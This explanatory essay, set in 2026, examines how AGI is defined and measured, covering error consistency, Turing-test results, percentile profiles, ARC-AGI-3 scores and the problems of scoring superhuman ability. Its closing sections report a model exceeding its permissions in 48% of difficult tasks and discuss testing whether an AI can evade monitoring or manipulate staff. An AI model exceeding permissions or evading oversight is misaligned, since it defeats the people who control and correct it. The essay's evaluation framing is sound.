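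Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, opposes a general pause but wants governments to slow the most advanced work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build its successor. This would give people time to examine each model before its mistakes could pass into the next. The wait alone would not enable them to judge superhuman work, so its value depends on what they learn during it.

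David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage, usually to keep out competitors. The suspicion is reasonable for some of Amodei's measures, since a rich company can afford assessments that would burden a small one. It fits the waiting period less well, because the wait would apply first to whoever had the strongest model and would let rivals catch up. Showing that Anthropic would benefit is no evidence that the danger is imaginary, since a company can profit from a rule that the public needs.

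Other critics worry about the effects of delay. Zuckerberg thinks holding back American models by even a month could let foreign developers get ahead, and that restricting powerful AI would concentrate it in a few hands. Suleyman, on the other side of the debate, describes the same pressure as a collective action problem in which less safe systems may develop faster. As with stopping at imitation, this is an argument for common rules, preferably international ones.

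The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz goes further in its techno-optimist manifesto, which Albergotti quotes: "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". Suppose this is right, and superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived. About five million people die each month, so a month's delay would lead to five million deaths, or about 0.06% of the world's population. A month's delay that reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.06 percentage points would still save more lives than it lost, even before counting future generations. The argument against delay therefore depends on either a very low estimate of the risk or good reason to think extra time wouldn't reduce it.

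Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's reason for a lower estimate, as Genewein and colleagues summarise it, is that AGI may be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones and slow enough for societies to adapt. AI's recent mathematical discoveries don't refute this, because hospitals and governments may take years to change how they work. But some dangers don't depend on how fast institutions change. Genewein and colleagues also mention an AI that found and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. An attacker with the same ability could start using it the same day.

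## How should progress toward each aim be measured?

A researcher who wants to copy human thinking would mark an exam differently from one who wants to surpass it. Suppose a person and three machines take the same exam, and the person gets 90 of 100 questions right. We can tell which machines surpass the person by counting right answers, but to tell which ones resemble the person, we also need to know which questions the person and each machine got wrong.

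Robert Geirhos and colleagues proposed a measure of this in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). Two test-takers agree on a question if both get it right or both get it wrong, and some agreement will happen by chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a person and a machine each answer 90% of the questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, they should both be right or both be wrong on 82% of the questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82).

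| Machine | Right answers | Mistakes shared with the person | Agreement | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| B | 90 | 1 | 82% | 0 |
| C | 90 | 6 | 92% | 0.56 |

Machine A does best on the exam, but its answers are no evidence that it thinks like the person. Machine C is the best candidate for a copy. Geirhos and colleagues found that error consistency between people and image-recognition networks was little above chance.

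Response times provide another test. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings and asked whether both were of the same object. The further one object had to be turned to match the other, the longer people took, as if they were rotating it in their heads. A program that compared coordinates might take the same time on every pair, which would make it a poor copy of the human mind even if it never made a mistake.

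A system can even do better on one aim while doing worse on the other. In Go, a network trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but it played worse.

A close match in behaviour doesn't prove that a machine has copied the human mind. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) points out that a machine and a person can take similar actions with different ideas about the problem. Researchers can learn more by changing the problem partway through and checking whether the machine and the person adjust in the same way.

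### The Turing test

Turing's imitation game tests whether a machine resembles a human. Robert French objected in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) that it therefore detects human habits rather than intelligence in general. He imagined islanders who had only ever seen seagulls fly, and who tested for flight by checking whether an object looked like a seagull on radar, a test that a helicopter would fail. French also suggested questions that would expose a machine, such as how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal. People answer from associations they have picked up over a lifetime, so a very intelligent machine could still give odd answers.

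French expected such questions to defeat any machine that hadn't lived as people do. This now seems doubtful, since language models can pick up many of the same associations from text. But his other point still holds, because a machine that learns what people think of "Flugblogs" has learned about people without becoming much more intelligent.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen tested language models in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Interrogators exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. If they couldn't tell the two apart, they would pick the machine half the time. The researchers told some models to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

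| Machine | How often interrogators picked it as the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing the character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, playing the character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, without the character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without the character | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without the character | 21% |

GPT-4.5 clearly passed this version of the test. But the instruction to play a character doubled its success rate without improving its reasoning, which supports French's argument. The result matters more for fraud than for AGI, because it suggests that people can't reliably tell from a short chat whether they are dealing with a machine.

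### Scoring machines against an educated adult

Most proposed measures of AGI now test a range of abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to go together in people. The ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed.

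GPT-4 scored 27% on this scale, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the most serious weakness was long-term memory storage.

A single total can hide a weakness like that. Suppose one system gets 9 out of 10 for each of ten abilities, and another gets full marks for nine of them and zero for storing memories. Both score 90%. The first might make a good colleague, but the second wouldn't remember anyone it had met the day before. The total also stops at 100%, so a system gets no extra credit for being far better than an educated adult at mathematics.

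The choice of theory causes a subtler problem because the ten abilities summarize how human skills cluster, and a machine's skills may cluster differently. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the kinds of question that people found easier tended to be harder for models.

### Percentiles and the best of 1,000 people

Google DeepMind's 2026 framework avoids a single total. Burnell and colleagues list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing words or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of these, bring the number to ten. Testing has three steps:

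1. **Test the system.** Evaluators give it many tasks for each faculty, including some that are easy for people and hard for machines. The tasks stay secret, so that no developer can train on them, and an outside group checks the results.
2. **Test people.** A large, representative sample of adults does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools.
3. **Build a profile.** For each faculty, evaluators work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms.

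A profile makes weaknesses easy to find. It would show, for example, that a system is above the human median on nine faculties but near the bottom on memory.

Its limits appear at the highest levels of performance. In a hypothetical game, 1,000 people and two machines are rated on the Elo scale used in chess, and the best person is rated 2400.

| Machine | Rating | People it outperforms | Expected score against the best person |
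|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2410 | 1,000 out of 1,000 | 51% |
| B | 3600 | 1,000 out of 1,000 | 99.9% |

Machines A and B both outperform everyone, so they have the same percentile. Yet A is about as good as the best person, while B would almost never lose to A or to that person. If a developer improved A until it matched B, the profile wouldn't change.

Outperforming everyone in the sample doesn't prove that a machine is superhuman, either. If 0.3% of the population were better than the machine, a random sample of 1,000 would include none of them about 5% of the time, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. In a country with 200 million adults, 0.3% is 600,000 people. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample covers the full range of human ability. They also mention the stricter standard of matching the best person in the sample, but say it is hard to estimate the uncertainty in that person's score.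 Under that standard, the top of the scale could depend on whether one exceptional person agreed to take part.

### Tests of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew, how much practice it had and how unfamiliar the tasks were. If two pupils speak equally good Spanish after 100 lessons, and one of them grew up speaking Italian, the other has learned more efficiently. Chollet argued against measuring skill itself, because developers can produce it with enough training data or build it in.

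Chollet's ARC tests are an attempt to apply this idea. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players aren't told the rules or the goal and have to work out both by experimenting. The designers tried to make the games depend only on basic knowledge that everyone has, and people can solve all of them.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains the scoring. If *h* is the number of actions a typical person needed to finish a level and *a* is the number the machine needed, the machine's score for that level is

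(h / a)²

A machine that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Scores rose very quickly:

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Developer's setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Zeng, Wang and colleagues report the early scores in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. ARC Prize reports the September results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal (2026) reports the November results in *ARC Prize 2026*.

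### Why the same model got two scores

The two columns differ in the software that connects the model to the game. The standard setup discards the model's reasoning after each action and keeps only any notes the model wrote. The developer's setup keeps the reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the standard setup limited its model's performance. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that using the same setup for everyone makes comparisons fair. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

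I think the standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies, while the developer's is closer to the conditions people had, since they kept their memories between moves. Comparing a score from one setup with a score from the other is an easy mistake to make. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage compared Astra's 99.9% in the developer's setup with Sol's 7.8% in the standard one. In the standard setup, the improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still enormous.

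The setup can affect scores more than the model's reasoning effort does. With reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the developer's setup, well above its best score in the standard setup. Zeng and colleagues got an even larger effect by having GPT-5.6 Sol write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. Its score on the public games rose from 13% to 95%, though they gave it a second attempt at games where it did badly and kept the better result.

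Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its tools, because people will use it that way. They accept the awkward consequence that a model becomes "more intelligent" when given better software, as a person might when given a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet, a test meant to measure its memory for history measures its ability to search instead.

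### What a perfect score leaves out

A machine can score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 without learning better than the best people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and its baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than this on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. It was much more efficient than a typical player, but it might not have beaten the best one.

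The score also leaves out most of that lead, because a level can earn at most 115%, which a machine reaches by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. Without the limit, using 51.7% fewer actions would earn about 430%. A future model that needed half as many actions as Astra would get almost the same score, so this test has the same problem as the percentile.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that the score doesn't count thinking. A machine could consider a million sequences of moves before choosing one, and the score would count one action. Astra's 99.9% run cost almost $19,000. That part of the test has 55 games, according to *Schema* (2026), so the run cost roughly $340 a game if Astra played each once. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Astra learned from less experience than people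 did but used a lot more money, and Chollet's definition doesn't include a way to weigh one against the other.

ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to distinguish people from machines for longer. It calls Astra's result a major milestone but not proof of AGI, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals. Its next test, planned for early 2027, will assess the ability to invent new ideas.

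### Measuring above the best people

Once a machine passes the best human, evaluators need a scale that doesn't end there. Four kinds of measure could provide one.

**Head-to-head play** can measure progress without human players, since machines can be rated on their games against one another. But a high rating is an average over the opponents a machine has met, and it can hide a serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit mistakes by KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person. Their program won more than 97% of its games by causing KataGo to blunder, although it played Go badly in general. Human experts could learn the same method and beat KataGo too. Head-to-head play also doesn't suit most work, such as nursing, which isn't a contest.

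**Open problems** have no human answer to copy, so solving one is strong evidence of ability beyond what people had achieved. Tests with known answers stop measuring progress much sooner, because systems approach the maximum score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

Unsolved problems are hard to turn into a score, however. Companies announce the ones their systems solve and seldom say how many they tried. Some problems are open only because few people have worked on them. It can also be unclear who deserves the credit. Within days of releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra only helped to check it. Faisal credits the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to Levent Alpöge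 working with Claude. Evaluators could avoid some of these difficulties by choosing the problems in advance, recording every attempt and reporting how much people helped.

**Forecasts** can be checked against what happens. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If you give an event a 70% chance and it happens, you score (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09.

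Chance limits how far any forecaster can outscore a human. Suppose each event in a set has an 80% chance of happening, and nobody can find out more in advance. A perfect forecaster says 80% every time and gets an average Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better. A decent human forecaster who says 70% averages 0.17. No intelligence could beat the human by more than 0.01 on average, and it would take about 250 unrelated questions to be fairly sure that the perfect forecaster was better. Forecasts about the distant future also take a long time to score.

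Goldfeder and colleagues want to measure their Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence by its **speed of adaptation**. They argue that testing what a system can already do requires an ever-growing list of tasks, whereas we can time how quickly it learns a new one. This scale can extend beyond the best human. But a task that is new to its designers may be familiar to a model trained on most of the internet. How systems rank also depends on whether we count actions, hours or computing power, as Astra's bill shows. And people still have to invent the tasks and recognise success, so the measure could miss skills that nobody thought to test.

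The Legg-Hutter measure avoids the human ceiling in theory, but nobody can calculate it.

### One system and several definitions

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought AGI had been reached, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. It compared the evidence on Astra with standards that researchers had proposed over several decades. Four of them show how much the answer can vary:

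| Standard | Evidence on GPT-6 Astra | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Pass for a person in conversation (Turing) | Results from earlier GPT models | Probably |
| Learn unfamiliar games as efficiently as people | Fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels | Yes, for these games |
| Outperform people at most valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using computers, and 41.4% on AutomationBench | Not established |
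| Complete eight of ten varied tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | No known successes at release | No |

There is little evidence about progress toward the charter's standard. EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that OpenAI gave no result for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's own test based on paid work.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI companies, chose the ten tasks with the policy researcher Miles Brundage in 2024. They include following the plot of a new film, writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar and making a Nobel-level discovery, the last two with little or no human help. *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes Marcus as saying at Astra's release that he knew of no AI that had done any of the ten. Since then, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has become a good candidate for the discovery task, unless Alpöge helped too much. Hardly any human could complete eight of the ten, so this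 standard is much higher than human-level ability.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive but expected it to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks. Early reactions to its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, give his prediction some support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that the newer model can solve extremely hard problems but still struggles to work out what the user wants. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it.

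### What a safety evaluator could miss

An evaluator who relied only on tests designed around people would lose track of a system just when it became most important to watch. Machines A and B have the same percentile, but a company might be able to contain one and not the other. Human oversight gets harder as the gap between machine and human ability grows, so the evaluator needs to know how large that gap is.

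Some abilities have no human baseline. Burnell and colleagues mention that machines can already sense their surroundings by laser and produce images directly, and they expect more abilities that don't fit their ten faculties. People can't coordinate 10,000 copies of themselves, so there is no human score to compare a machine's with, yet this ability could matter more to safety than any of the ten faculties.

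Tests for people also leave many abilities unchecked because almost everyone has them. A driving examiner watches someone for less than an hour and then lets them drive for decades. This works because a person who can park and change lanes will almost certainly also recognise a child in the road. In 2003, Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a program of about 960 lines that scored above the human average on some IQ tests but could do nothing else. Evaluators of AI therefore have to test directly for the abilities they care about.

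Ability is also different from behaviour. OpenAI tested its models without the safeguards it uses in its products, to see whether they would exceed their permissions when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. A profile of the two models' cognitive abilities would show that Astra was more capable, but would not show this difference in behaviour.

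*Beyond the Imitation Game* argues that comparisons with people will become less reliable as machines develop their own goals and ways of thinking. Its claim that current models can't explore and adapt looks out of date after ARC-AGI-3, and its forecast that machines will keep drifting further from human values is speculative. But even if that forecast is wrong, comparison with people is a weak way to measure machine progress.

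Evaluators can test for many dangers without comparing an AI to humans. A bank that hires a burglar to test a safe needs to know whether he can get in, how long he takes and whether the alarm goes off, not how he ranks among burglars. Evaluators can test whether an AI can break into a particular network, evade the monitoring meant to catch it, or persuade an employee to hand over a password. If the defences fail, it makes little difference whether a person could have done the same.
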